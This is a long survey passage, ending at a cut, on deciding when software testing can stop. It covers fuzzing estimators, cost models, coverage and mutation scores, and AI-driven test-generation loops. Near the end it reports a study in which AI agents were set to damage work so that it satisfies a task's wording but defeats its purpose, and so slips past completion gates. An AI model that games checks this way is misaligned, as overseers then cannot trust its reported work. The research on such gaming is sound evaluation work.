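Most widely used fuzzers are coverage-guided. They keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it to produce more inputs. This works well, but it breaks the assumption that every input comes from the same distribution.

In a talk, Böhme (2023) gave the example of a program that fails only on the input "bad!". A random four-character string has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of being that input. If the fuzzer already has "bad?" and changes one character at random, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. The chance of triggering the failure rises sharply once the fuzzer has stored a useful input, and nothing in the earlier runs indicates that it will.

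In 2018, Böhme found that the estimators worked reasonably well with AFL, which is coverage-guided. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for unguided fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk in guided ones. An engineer who relies on them may stop when the target requires a run orders of magnitude longer.

The 2021 paper proposed two kinds of correction, and Lee and Böhme tested both with guided fuzzing on their eight programs. The Reset estimator counts only code seen once since the fuzzer last stored a new input. Its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program, and typically about 2,600 times too low. The Mean Local estimator calculates a separate estimate for each stored input and weights it by the chance that the fuzzer will pick that input next. Its estimates were typically about 70 times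 too high.

Counting runs instead of code elements reduced the Mean Local error to a factor of about 33. The estimate was about twice the true value for SQLite, but still about 600 times too high for zlib. One reason is that the method gives a high default estimate to stored inputs that the fuzzer hasn't used yet. The corrected method is the safer choice for deciding when to stop, but it could keep a fuzzer running long after it has become unproductive.

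Another proposal is to wait until the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice, on the theory that feedback from earlier runs makes little difference by then. The libjpeg-turbo run had not reached this point after a day, when it had seen 95 elements once and 42 twice. The mathematical argument assumes that all elements are equally likely, which is unrealistic for programs. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the proposal by comparing guided with unguided fuzzers and by using artificial programs in which all the code is known to be reachable.

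A generate-and-test loop also changes the program, so a repair can make these counts out of date, just as it ends a clean run.

### When another day of testing costs more than it saves

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't tell a developer how much risk to accept. In *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (1988), Dalal and Mallows treated this as a question of cost. They looked for the stopping time that minimises the expected value of this loss:

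L = f(t) − c·K(t) + b·N

- t is the time spent on testing.
- f(t) is the cost of testing for that long, including what the developer loses by releasing later.
- K(t) is the number of bugs found by time t.
- c is the amount saved by fixing a bug before release instead of after.
- N is the total number of bugs, which is unknown.
- b is the cost of fixing one bug after release.

The formula counts every bug at the higher, post-release cost, then subtracts the savings on bugs found before release. The post-release cost of all the bugs doesn't depend on when testing stops, so the decision depends only on how the cost of more testing compares with the savings from finding more bugs.

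In the simplest version, testing costs a fixed amount f per day, and testers find each remaining bug at the same average rate, μ per day. If they have found k bugs by day t, the expected number left is k/(e^(μt) − 1). Multiplying this by μ gives the number they should find in the next day, and multiplying that by c, the saving per bug found, gives the day's expected saving. Testing should stop once this saving is no more than f, which is when the expected number of bugs left has fallen to f/(cμ).

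A later note with the same title tried this on simulated data. Each bug found before release saved a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, and μ was about 0.019. Under the rule, testing ended on day 82, after 989 bugs, with an estimated 261 left. The estimate was right, since the simulation had started with 1,250 bugs. If each bug found early had saved the cost of a full day's testing, testing would have continued under the same formula until about day 166 and left about 52 bugs.

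So a developer can follow the rule correctly and release software that almost certainly contains hundreds of bugs. The estimate was accurate partly because the simulation matched the model's assumptions that all bugs are equally hard to find and that repairs never introduce new ones. Real software meets neither condition, although Dalal and Mallows also considered separate classes of bugs.

The costs are hard to estimate too. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), Dalal and Mallows included customer dissatisfaction in the cost of releasing faulty software. A single average cost also can't represent a rare fault that silently corrupts data. Still, the rule implies that if AI agents reduced f to a tenth and nothing else changed, the developer should keep testing until only a tenth as many bugs were left.

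### Inputs the fuzzer cannot produce

The most serious limit on the statistical estimates is that they cover only inputs the fuzzer can produce. Böhme noted that his claims hold only for inputs that AFL can make from its starting files with its available changes. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) states that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. When the estimated discovery probability nears zero, the fuzzer may simply have run out of new things it can do.

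GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a bug that appears only when libxml2, one of the eight programs in Lee and Böhme's tests, receives an input larger than 2 gigabytes. AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte, so clean runs under that limit are not evidence against this bug, no matter how many there are. The same article reports 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code.

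A fuzzer can find more when it feeds inputs to a program in a different way. Lee and Böhme chose the compression library zlib as one of their test programs because a billion generated inputs had not crashed it. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how an AI model wrote new test harnesses, small programs that pass generated inputs to different parts of the library. The harnesses covered a dozen entry points and produced several findings, which the company was still disclosing to zlib's maintainers when it published the article.

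Compiler researchers say that a compiler has become "immune" to a fuzzer when the fuzzer's programs can't trigger the remaining bugs, or trigger them only very rarely. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson, in *CSMITHEDGE*, quote Regehr's report from July 2019 that a million Csmith tests had run overnight on LLVM without finding a crash or a miscompilation. Yet Csmith easily found failures in the original Claude compiler. Immunity therefore belongs to a particular pair of compiler and fuzzer. (A test suite can similarly exhaust a set of faults planted to measure it, while missing faults of other kinds.)

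Csmith's checks on risky arithmetic contribute to the problem because they can prevent the compiler from applying some optimizations. Even-Mendoza and colleagues built a version that sometimes relaxes Csmith's restrictions, removes unnecessary checks, and uses other tools to catch programs with undefined behaviour. It generated about 215 usable programs an hour, compared with 346 for Csmith, but it found seven new miscompilation bugs in GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler that intensive testing with ordinary Csmith had missed. The new version reached only modestly more of the code in GCC and LLVM, so a tester who tracked only code coverage might have had little reason to expect these bugs.

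### Lebar's campaigns with AI agents

Writing a new fuzzer used to take a lot of work, but agents can now do much of it. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes two attempts. In January 2026, Lebar, a compiler engineer, wrote a fuzzer with Codex and aimed it at one optimization pass in LLVM. It found five bugs in a few weeks and then slowed down. In May, Lebar tried the same technique on ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler for graphics processors. Within three days Lebar had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and a week later about 80.

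In May, the model wrote the whole fuzzer and changed it after every bug to avoid finding the same one again. Lebar never looked at the code and credits the improvement to a newer model. But the two campaigns also had different targets, and January's figure is for bugs, while several of the 40 programs may have triggered the same bug. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from the model. A second target in May, LLVM's backend for AMD graphics processors, produced bugs at about the same rate as ptxas.

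Eventually both May fuzzers slowed down too, taking hours to find each new bug. Lebar then asked groups of 50 agents to look for bugs by reading the source code of the AMD backend. They reported one every four minutes, and almost two a minute when they moved on to LLVM's backend for ordinary x86 processors. Neither rate had started to fall when Lebar stopped the agents. Some reports were wrong, and the bugs were less serious on average than those the fuzzers found. But in one of the first 30 or so that Lebar checked, LLVM split a protected memory write into two unprotected ones, which can silently corrupt data shared by several threads. Lebar thought this bug would have been very hard for a fuzzer to find.

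The fuzzers cost around $1,000 for a few days of work when Lebar paid by usage. The agents reading code cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. The day after Lebar published these results, Anthropic released a new model that, in preliminary experiments, cut the cost of finding each more serious bug to perhaps a fifth.

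## How can we tell whether the tests were able to find a fault?

A fuzzer records which code its inputs reached, but a test can run a faulty line and still pass if the fault makes no difference for that input. A clean run is better evidence if the same tests would have failed on a faulty version of the program. To check this, testers can measure how much of the program the tests run, or plant faults and count how many the tests detect.

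Both methods give an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is good enough. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, define it as a function of the program, the test set and the specification (what the code must do). The function can return yes or no, or a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of the code that the tests have run. A tester adding tests for a program that isn't changing can stop when the criterion returns yes. In the larger cycle of testing and repair, according to Zhu and colleagues, the criterion affects how much confidence a clean result deserves but doesn't decide when the cycle should end.

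### A test set that would prove correctness

Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that tests can show the absence of errors if the criterion used to select them is both reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set meeting the criterion passes all of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that meets the criterion reveals it.

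To prove this, suppose the program contains an error. Because the criterion is valid, at least one adequate test set fails. Because the criterion is also reliable, adequate test sets either all pass or all fail, so the set the tester ran must fail too. Therefore, if that set passes, the program contains no error.

It is hard for a criterion to be both reliable and valid. Suppose a sign-up form should accept people aged 18 and over, but the programmer mistakenly wrote `age > 18` instead of `age >= 18`. If the criterion asks for one age below 18 and one age of 18 or more, the pair 10 and 30 would pass but the pair 10 and 18 would fail, so the criterion isn't reliable. A criterion that asked for exactly 10 and 30 would be reliable, since only one test set meets it, but it wouldn't be valid, because that set never reveals the mistake.

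For this function, the tester could try every age from 0 to 120. Most programs have too many inputs for that, and no general method can choose a small set that is sufficient. Such a method would let a computer decide whether any two programs always give the same output, by treating one as the specification of the other and running the chosen tests. No procedure can decide that for all programs. As Zhu and colleagues recount, Howden pointed out in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid, and researchers turned to practical approximations.

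### What coverage leaves unchecked

The most common approximation is coverage. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of its branches, so a tester has to make each condition come out both true and false. Path coverage counts whole routes from the start of the program to the end, and a program with a loop can have an enormous number of them. Modified condition coverage is stricter and requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision that combines n conditions, or 32 tests for five. The aviation standard DO-178B requires a closely related measure for the most critical aircraft software.

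The tests at ages 10 and 30 score 100% on all four measures because the age check has one condition and two paths. They would still pass and score 100% if the code mistakenly used `age > 18`. Coverage records that the tests evaluated the condition both ways, but not whether they tried age 18, the only age at which the right and wrong conditions give different results.

Coverage also doesn't depend on the oracle. If the tester removed the expected answers from both tests and only ran the function, coverage would stay at 100%. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that some test suites ran all of the code but detected only 4% of the faults that the researchers had planted.

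### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing directly measures whether a test suite detects changes in a program. Starting with a program that passes its suite, a tool makes many copies, called mutants, each with one small change. It chooses the changes from a list of mutation operators, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, replacing a constant with 0, or deleting a statement. The tool then runs the suite on every mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if all the tests pass.

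Two operators, one replacing the comparison and the other replacing the constant, give six mutants of the age check. The table shows each version's answers, with the wrong ones in bold.

| Condition in the code | Age 10 | Age 30 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` (original) | refuse | accept | accept |
| `age > 18` | refuse | accept | **refuse** |
| `age < 18` | **accept** | **refuse** | **refuse** |
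| `age <= 18` | **accept** | **refuse** | accept |
| `age == 18` | refuse | **refuse** | accept |
| `age != 18` | **accept** | accept | **refuse** |
| `age >= 0` | **accept** | accept | accept |

The tests at 10 and 30 kill five of the six mutants, for a mutation score of 83%. The surviving mutant, `age > 18`, shows that a test at 18 is missing. Adding that test kills the mutant and raises the score to 100%.

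Even a full score covers only the mutants that the tool's operators produce. If a later edit changed the condition to `age >= 17`, the tests at 10, 18 and 30 would all still pass. A tool that replaces constants only with 0 never produces that mutant, so the tests can get a full score without a test at 17.

### Mutants that no test can kill

Some changes make no difference to what the program does. *Lecture 2* of a software engineering course uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. It returns a if `a < b`, and b otherwise. Changing the condition to `a <= b` affects which branch runs only when the numbers are equal, and then both branches return the same value. The changed program is called an equivalent mutant, and no test can detect it. A very similar change to the age check produced a real fault.

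The mutation score should leave out equivalent mutants, which always give the same output as the original program. No tool can identify all of them, because no tool can decide for every pair of programs whether their outputs always match. This limit also rules out a perfect adequacy criterion. A tool can settle some cases, such as when the program has few enough inputs to try them all. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) exhaustively checked only two of its four modules and reported its scores under two conventions.

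Checking by hand which surviving mutants are equivalent is slow and error-prone, so researchers often assume that any mutant the developers' complete suite doesn't kill is equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, made this assumption for five Java programs, which removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants. Some of those were probably ordinary faults that the developers' tests missed. The assumption also gives the complete suite a score of 100% by definition, so the scores can be used to compare smaller suites but not to judge the complete one.

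### Why small faults might stand in for real ones

Real faults are often larger than a changed comparison, so tests that kill mutants may not find them. Mutation testing relies on two premises to connect killing mutants with finding real faults.

The competent-programmer hypothesis is that a wrong program is usually close to a right one. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues wanted a finite set of tests that would establish correctness. The hypothesis made this goal look less hopeless because the tests would have to rule out only the wrong programs that a competent programmer who understood the task might have written.

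Tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) called this the coupling effect in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. For example, someone might rewrite the age check as a list of permitted ages and start the list at 19 by mistake. The new code looks nothing like the mutant `age > 18`, but the test at 18 that killed the mutant also catches the new fault.

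DeMillo and colleagues claimed this only for "many cases", and both premises are empirical. The competent-programmer hypothesis was also about people. A coding agent may write fluent code for a slightly different problem from the one specified, and that code may not be close to a correct program.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Inozemtseva and Holmes randomly drew 31,000 smaller suites from the test suites of five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. Each smaller suite had 3, 10, 30 or more tests, up to 3,000 where the program had enough. For each one, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

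They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always has the higher mutation score, and 0 if this is true for only half the pairs of suites. Over suites of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites have higher coverage and kill more mutants because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was lower for every program. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, a date library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

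Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage helps identify code that needs more tests, but that a fixed coverage figure is a poor target. A stricter kind of coverage didn't help, since the three kinds ranked the suites almost identically. The study is a limited guide to when to stop, because few of the random suites reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship between coverage and fault detection. It also counted mutants, not real faults.

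### Mutants compared with real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite from before they found it with the same suite plus one new or stronger test that exposed it. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should also kill more mutants.

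For 73% of the faults, adding a test that found the fault also raised the suite's mutation score. The mutation score was more sensitive than statement coverage, rising in 75% of the comparisons against 46% for coverage. However, when the new test ran no additional code, it killed only two more mutants on average. The programs together had 230,000 mutants, so a suite could become able to find a real fault with almost no change in its score.

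For another 10% of the faults, better mutation operators might have helped. In one case, the code searched for the first dot in a name when it should have searched for the last. In others, the programmer had passed two arguments in the wrong order. Mutation tools could plant such faults, but the usual operators didn't.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) reported less encouraging results in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*. They used 231 faults from the same Java collection and 68 from C programs, and drew 10,000 random test suites of each size for each fault. When they ignored suite size, most correlations between mutation score and finding the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they held size fixed, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

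Yet the suites with the highest scores were better at finding faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring tenth of suites with random suites of the same size. The top suites found 138 of the Java faults significantly more often, by an average of 11%, and 59 of the C faults significantly more often, by an average of 46%. They were not significantly better at finding the remaining 102 faults.

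Their explanation is that most mutants are irrelevant to any given fault. At least half of the faults had a mutant that was detected by almost the same tests. But fewer than 1% of the mutants were of this kind, and the rest added noise to the score. A difference between scores of 80% and 85% may therefore mean little, even though a particular surviving mutant shows exactly which test is missing.

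Researchers still disagree about whether to hold suite size fixed. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) reviewed four well-known studies with contradictory conclusions, including the three above. The fourth, by Gopinath and colleagues, had compared 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed and that suite size added nothing to the prediction. The 2020 paper argued that size is not a confounding factor and that experimenters shouldn't manipulate it. Developers add a test because something is still untested, rather than drawing equal-sized suites at random from a pool, so a suite with a higher score tends to be larger.

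That objection weakens the finding that coverage and mutation scores are nearly useless when test suite size is fixed. Even so, neither score is a probability that the program is correct, and none of the four studies estimated that probability.

### Mutants in Google's code review

Google uses mutants to suggest individual tests. Running a whole suite against every mutant of a large program takes a lot of computation, and most mutants are unproductive, meaning a developer would gain little by writing a test for them. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes a system that mutates only the lines a developer has just changed and shows selected mutants during code review. The system generated almost 17 million mutants for 760,000 changes, but reviewers saw only about 2 million, or between two and three per change.

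Petrović, Ivanković and Fraser (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, followed almost 15 million mutants. Developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests, and fewer mutants survived in their later changes. The researchers also generated mutants for the code changes that had introduced high-priority faults, which Google had since fixed. They found that mutation testing would have shown the developer a surviving mutant connected with the fault. The developer would still have had to notice the mutant and write the right test, so mutation testing could have helped prevent these faults but would not necessarily have done so.

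### Test suites written by language models

All of these studies used tests written by people or by older test-generation tools. Language models usually write tests after reading the code, and they can reach high coverage quickly. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites that ran had close to 100% line coverage, but their mutation scores varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.11. When nearly every suite has full coverage, coverage can't distinguish the good ones from the bad. Suites with more tests had somewhat lower mutation scores, with a correlation of −0.31, so a large number of model-written tests isn't evidence that they can find faults either.

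*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of these scores with the detection of real bugs. It covers 318 Java methods, each with a real bug and a later fix. Eleven models wrote 101,123 tests, and two of the models were run both with and without extended reasoning. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one.

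When the models had read the fixed code, those whose suites had higher average branch coverage found more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation for mutation score was the same. Both figures are based on only 13 points, one for each model setting. Among suites written by the same model, the relationship almost disappeared, and the correlation with coverage was typically below 0.2. This is probably because a more capable model writes tests that are better in every respect, so its scores reflect its general ability more than the quality of any one suite.

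This matters for a stopping rule because a team can reasonably use coverage or mutation scores to choose which model should write its tests, but it learns much less from comparing that model's suites, such as one that reached 90% yesterday and one that reached 95% today. Suite size made little difference in this study, unlike in the older ones. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen suggest this is because the number of tests a model writes reflects how much there is to test in the method, whereas earlier researchers set the number themselves.

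The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 895 complex Java functions. They listed what each function's tests ought to try, instead of giving each suite a single score. They checked whether the tests supplied each relevant special input value. For error handling and other branches, they planted faults there and checked whether the tests detected them.

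Predictably, the tests often missed unusual inputs and error handling. They tried both values of a true-or-false input more than 93% of the time. When relevant, they tried a missing value (null in Java) 34.8% of the time, an empty input 38.8% of the time and a negative number 23.8% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tests scored 0.10 for error-handling code and 0.31 for default branches, which run when no listed case applies. Tests of simpler functions had the same gaps, but smaller ones. People also concentrate on normal inputs when they write tests, so a model that adds tests to a human-written suite may leave many of the same cases untested.

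Shi and colleagues suggest using such a list to direct further tests. Other researchers give surviving mutants to a model and ask it for tests that kill them. Either way, the new tests can only target what the list or the mutants contain.

### Faults that no mutant represents

Just and colleagues found no suitable mutation operator for 63 of their 357 faults. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it. In another seven, the developers fixed the fault by deleting code that should never have been there. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. With large integers, the product can overflow to zero even when neither number is zero. Small changes to the correct version don't reproduce that fault.

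These 63 faults were all in code that existed. Coverage and mutation testing can't reveal a check that nobody wrote, because there is no code to cover or mutate. If the sign-up form should also refuse ages above 120 as typing errors, but the programmer forgot to add that check, the tests can still reach full coverage and kill all six mutants. The Claude compiler's failure to reject invalid programs was an omission of this kind.

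Zhu and colleagues call coverage and similar measures program-based, because these measures derive the required tests from the code. A specification-based criterion measures whether the tests exercise each required feature. It can reveal the missing age limit if the specification mentions that limit. Zhu and colleagues noted wide agreement that testers should use both the code and the specification.

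Neither source helps if the tester misreads the specification. Suppose the programmer and the tester both take "18 and over" to mean "over 18". The code says `age > 18`, and the tests expect it to refuse 10 and 18 and accept 30. The two operators again produce six mutants, and these tests kill every one. The program turns away every 18-year-old with full coverage and a mutation score of 100%. (Such shared errors are a particular risk when one model writes both the code and the tests.)

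The tester can also take the expected answer from the code itself. Zhao and colleagues describe a Java method that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters. The buggy version returned false when one of them was stored as a different type of object. A model that read the buggy code wrote a test asserting that the two texts were not equal, but when given the fixed code, it asserted that they were. When the models had read buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to whether their tests found the bug, even in comparisons between models.

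Mutation testing was no use in that setting because it requires a suite that passes on the original program. A test that exposes an existing bug fails on that program, so the tester has to remove it before computing the score. For example, if the code says `age > 18` and a test correctly expects it to accept an 18-year-old, the tester would have to remove that test.

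## What does it show when an AI-driven loop leaves no planted fault undetected?

Writing a test for every surviving mutant is tedious for a person, but a language model can do it in minutes, and several research groups have automated this. One model writes a first test suite, and a mutation tool lists the mutants that survive it. A critic, either the same model or another, then writes tests to kill those mutants, and the cycle repeats. Unlike the loop that built the Claude compiler, this one usually improves the tests and leaves the program unchanged.

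A test suite that kills every mutant may miss other kinds of fault. A loop can also stop killing mutants while some of the survivors could still be killed.

### When the loop stops

*Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) describes MuTAP, a system intended to generate tests that detect every planted fault, or mutant. MuTAP shows a model one undetected mutant at a time and asks for tests that detect it. It stops when the tests detect every mutant or when the model has seen all the undetected ones, so some can remain undetected. In the paper's worked example, the first tests detected 6 of 10 mutants and the final tests detected 9. On 164 small Python programs, the average mutation score was 93.57%.

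MuTAP also assumes that the program is right. If a test's expected answer differs from the program's, MuTAP replaces it with the program's answer. Given the faulty sign-up form that used `age > 18`, MuTAP would change a correct test for an 18-year-old to expect a refusal.

*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) has the model decide whether a failing test exposes a bug in the code or is itself wrong. Once all the tests pass, a mutation stage plants faults in the code and has the model improve the tests until it has dealt with every fault they missed or used up its retries. The share of Java problems solved in a single run rose from 71.65% to 80.85% over the whole process, but it had already reached 79.57% before the system generated any tests. Ravi and colleagues did not measure whether the mutation stage improved the tests.

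A fixed list of mutants eventually runs out. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, a system that avoids this with a second agent that keeps planting new faults. This agent plants them on lines that the tests don't reach and on lines where earlier mutants survived. The mutation score rises after the test agent's turn and falls after the mutant agent's, so a high score at one moment is a poor reason to stop. AdverTest instead runs for a set number of rounds. The test agent goes last, and the system returns the final tests without running them against the surviving mutants.

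More rounds did increase the share of bugs that the tests detected, from 35.3% to 67.6% over nine rounds on a sample of real Java bugs, with one of the larger jumps at round 7. In the main experiment, on 200 real bugs, AdverTest detected 66.6%, compared with 61.4% for the best earlier system based on language models and 44.4% for EvoSuite, a search-based tool. All the tools wrote their tests from the corrected version of each program and could take the expected answers from it, but a developer checking new code has no corrected version.

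The source of the mutants mattered too. When Chang and colleagues replaced the mutant agent with a conventional mutation tool, detection on a sample of 50 bugs fell from 54% to 46%. In a separate trial on 12 Python bugs, AdverTest at first found 7. Many of the lines that the tests ran had no mutants, so no surviving mutant could show that those lines were poorly tested. After the team added mutants there, AdverTest found 11.

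*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that looks for one undetected fault in each class, a self-contained unit of code, rather than trying to kill every mutant. Given a description of a past privacy bug, a model plants a similar one. As soon as a mutant compiles and passes the existing tests, ACH stops searching that class. If the mutant seems to behave differently from the original, ACH tries to generate a test that kills it. It proposes the test to engineers only if the test passes reliably on the original code and fails on the mutant. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) therefore describes the tests as "guaranteed to catch those mutants".

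*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that this guarantee avoids the problem of equivalent mutants, since a mutant that some test kills can't be equivalent. But the guarantee covers only the planted fault and doesn't show how many others the tests would miss. ACH produced 9,095 mutants from 10,795 classes, classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour, and wrote 571 tests. Nearly half of the tests (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that measured only coverage would have discarded them. In trials with two messaging products, engineers accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

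Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, used a version of the rule that waits for quiet rounds. The four rules leave different things open:

| System | When it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| MuTAP | No mutants survive, or the model has seen every survivor | Mutants that the model tried and failed to kill |
| AdverTest | After a set number of rounds | Survivors among the newest mutants |
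| Otterson's loop | No mutants survive, two rounds bring no new kill, or four rounds have passed | Mutants that this critic cannot kill |
| ACH | After one undetected mutant per class | Any other fault in the class |

### Two critics and the same ten survivors

In Otterson's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first tests for each Python module. The critic was either Claude Sonnet 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs about the same per token. A conventional tool made the mutants, and each new test had to pass twice on the original code before its kills counted, so no model judged another model's work.

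The first experiment compared a single round of test writing with the full loop, using Claude in both roles. It began with five modules, but repeated technical failures left one without a valid result for the loop. The other four had 303 mutants that their existing tests, if any, did not kill. The single round killed 192 of these. The loop killed the same 192 and 105 more, for a total of 297.

The critic may not account for all 105, because each run started with its own first suite and these suites vary a lot. When Otterson later had Claude write five first suites for a module called packaging, they killed between 29 and 45 of the module's 69 mutants.

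On another module, graph-guard, 22 mutants had survived the existing tests. With Claude as critic, the loop killed 17 of them before it stopped making progress. With GPT as critic, it killed all 22. The second run showed that tests could kill the five mutants left over from the first, which anyone who saw only the first run might have concluded were equivalent. The two runs started from different initial test suites, so the critic may not explain the difference.

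In the second experiment, Otterson froze each first suite and gave both critics the same copy, with five suites for each of the four modules. Every frozen suite for graph-guard killed 12 of the 22 mutants, leaving 10. Claude killed 5 of those 10 in all five runs, while GPT killed all 10 in four runs and 7 in the other. In three of Claude's runs the software accepted every reply, so technical failures don't explain the pattern. Claude's five identical results showed only the limits of this critic, though they might look like good evidence that the remaining mutants were equivalent.

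Across the four modules, Claude as critic killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the first suites had missed, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%. Module averages ranged from 50% on graph-guard to 99% on idna, a library for international domain names. The interval is only a rough guide because it is based on four modules, two of which came from Otterson's own projects.

The 78% was also scored on the same mutants that Otterson had asked the critic to kill, so it measures how well the critic did that task. The experiment did not test what else the finished suites could detect, using either a separate set of mutants or real bugs.

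### A critic cut off in mid-answer

An earlier version of the analysis had found that GPT was a much better critic than Claude. GPT killed 217 mutants that Claude missed, and Claude killed none that GPT missed. If each of these mutants had been equally likely to be killed only by GPT or only by Claude, the probability of a result this lopsided would have been 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

The cause was that the software running the experiment cut replies off at 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Claude wrote much longer replies than GPT. The software rejected test files that were cut off, gave a reason that seemed unrelated to length, and counted no kills. On packaging, this happened in both of Claude's rounds as critic. The loop was set to stop after two rounds without a kill, so it ended as though Claude had run out of mutants it could kill.

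None of the automatic checks caught the problem. It was found in a review of the finished analysis, during an examination of why these particular rounds were failing. With a higher limit, Claude killed 32 more mutants on packaging, matching GPT there. Another 185 mutants in GPT's lead came from the module that never produced a valid rerun. The remaining difference of five mutants, all on graph-guard, was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625).

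Otterson then made the software record any of Claude's replies that reached the token limit. In the second experiment, three replies still hit the new limit of 32,000 tokens. In one run on packaging, a formatting error followed by a cut-off reply left Claude with no kills, while GPT killed 39 of the same 40 survivors. That run accounts for 59% of GPT's lead in the second experiment. A rule that waits for quiet rounds should therefore count only rounds in which the critic's tests ran.

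### Zero false accepts in 209, then 14 in 60

Planted faults can also lose their value when people repair a check until it catches all of them. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this on gates, checks outside an agent's control that must pass before its work counts as done. Their catalogue has 69 tasks, such as balancing a ledger or completing a set of operating instructions, each with its own gate. They damaged work that a gate had accepted, then ran the gate again. They counted a false accept if the damaged work still passed.

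A program made 171 of the damaged versions by emptying files or replacing their contents with blank space or filler text. Five AI agents made another 38. The agents saw each task's description but not its gate, and tried to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. This testing exposed 47 defects in gates that had already passed review.

It also exposed an error in the counting. In 84 of 233 cases from the first program, which included some harmless changes, the gate reported that it could not run. The software left those cases out of the false-accept rate, which looked perfect for the rest.

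The repaired gates accepted none of the 209 damaged versions. This gives a nominal false-accept rate below about 1.8% at 95% confidence, but that bound may not hold for other faults, because the team had used these same faults to guide the repairs.

The team then left the gates unchanged and damaged the work in a new way, removing its content but keeping its structure. Documents kept their headings but lost the text beneath them, and programs kept their functions but lost the instructions inside. The gates accepted 21 of the 67 damaged versions. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked all 21 against the task requirements and found that the gates had been right to accept 7. For example, one task forbids fixed waiting times in tests, and a test with no instructions contains no fixed waiting times.

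Without those 7, there were 14 false accepts in 60, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval of 14.4% to 35.4%. This correction could only lower the rate, because the review covered only versions the gates had accepted.

Three of the 14 came from an incomplete repair. The team had earlier fixed the gate for operating instructions, which had accepted the right headings with nothing under them, but had not fixed the same defect in the gates for a privacy policy, a non-disclosure agreement and a data-processing agreement. A data-processing agreement made up entirely of headings therefore passed. The original faults could not reveal this, because emptying a file also removes its headings, and the gates detected missing headings.

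The two rates differ partly because they concern different kinds of damage. Testing more emptied files would probably have given another result near zero, even if the files were new to the team. The team needed a new kind of fault to find the remaining defects. The 23.3% rate is not a forecast for real use, because nobody knows how often agents hand in documents with headings and no text. The sample is also small, and the same team wrote the tasks, the gates and the programs that damaged the work.

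### Checks that absence can satisfy

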